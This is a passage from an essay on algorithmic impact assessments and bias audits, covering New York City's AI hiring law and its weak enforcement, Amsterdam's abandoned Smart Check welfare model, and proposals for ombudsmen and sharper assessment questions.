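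If a tool selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require the auditor to find out what caused the difference. In Huang and colleagues' invented hiring model, an audit might show that few women got through, but not that the question about night shifts was responsible.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had students search the websites of 391 employers, and the students found only 18 audits. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because it applies only to tools that largely replace or outweigh human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* adds that no mechanism exists for verifying what employers publish.

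In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city agency that enforces the law. The audit called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, while the agency had found one (RiskTemplate, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). According to a Comptroller's newsletter reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the agency had particular trouble spotting violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor published an audit. Applicants therefore often didn't know that a tool had screened them.

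The agency could do this job without a theory of structural injustice, but it had to know which companies used which tools, and it mostly depended on the companies to disclose this. It has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees. If the researchers talk to workers as well as employers, they may learn things that an impact ratio doesn't measure.

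### Whether the forms are worth filling in

One can defend assessments without claiming that they reveal social structure. Dialogic's *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes*, which presents a new version of the Dutch tool, says the tool helps prevent organisations from rushing an algorithm into use before anyone has examined the consequences. Smart Check partly supports this. The team knew that the city would cancel the project if they couldn't correct the bias, and Groot Wassink stopped it because it failed a condition about discrimination. He didn't have to understand why the errors had shifted from one group to another. Setting the condition in advance made it harder for enthusiasts to explain the result away.

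Assessments also leave records. Reporters could examine Smart Check because the city had documented it and handed over the documents, the code and several versions of the model. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing data about individual applicants, so the reporters wrote tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and sent back the totals. This is how the reporters discovered the problem with parents. Other cities could copy the arrangement, although outsiders must trust the staff to report the numbers honestly.

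A record helps only if someone keeps it accurate. Smart Check's entry in the Algorithm Register, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use. But the entry still describes the model as treating almost all groups more equally than the existing process does and judging applications better than staff can. Someone from another city who read only this entry might conclude that the idea was worth copying.

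Published assessments can also give people grounds to challenge a system. If an assessment shows that an agency never tested its model on people without a fixed address, a rejected applicant can raise that in court. But she needs to know that the system exists, and she probably needs a lawyer.

The main criticism of assessments is that the people who complete them lack the knowledge the forms are meant to record. Suppose the hospital had filled in a form like the one in Article 27. It might have listed "patients with complex needs" under affected groups and "some scores may be inaccurate" under risks. An official could have approved these answers in good faith, and they would not have led her to discover the difference in spending between equally sick Black and White patients.

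Involving more people would help with some of this. Södertörn University (2025) recommends requiring public bodies to include caseworkers and citizens' representatives in design, and creating an "algorithm ombudsman" in each EU country. An ombudsman who received complaints about many systems could notice that the same proxy kept failing across them, a pattern no single office would see. Amsterdam's experience suggests that representatives also need a way to make officials respond to them.

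Adding better questions to assessment forms would take fewer resources. A form could ask what the target variable measures, for whom it is likely to be a poor measure, and what staff found when they compared the scores with other evidence, such as health records or a random sample of files. The hospital could not have answered the last question without making the comparison. Amsterdam could have answered it more easily before the pilot if it had sent caseworkers a random sample of flagged and unflagged applications without telling them the scores.
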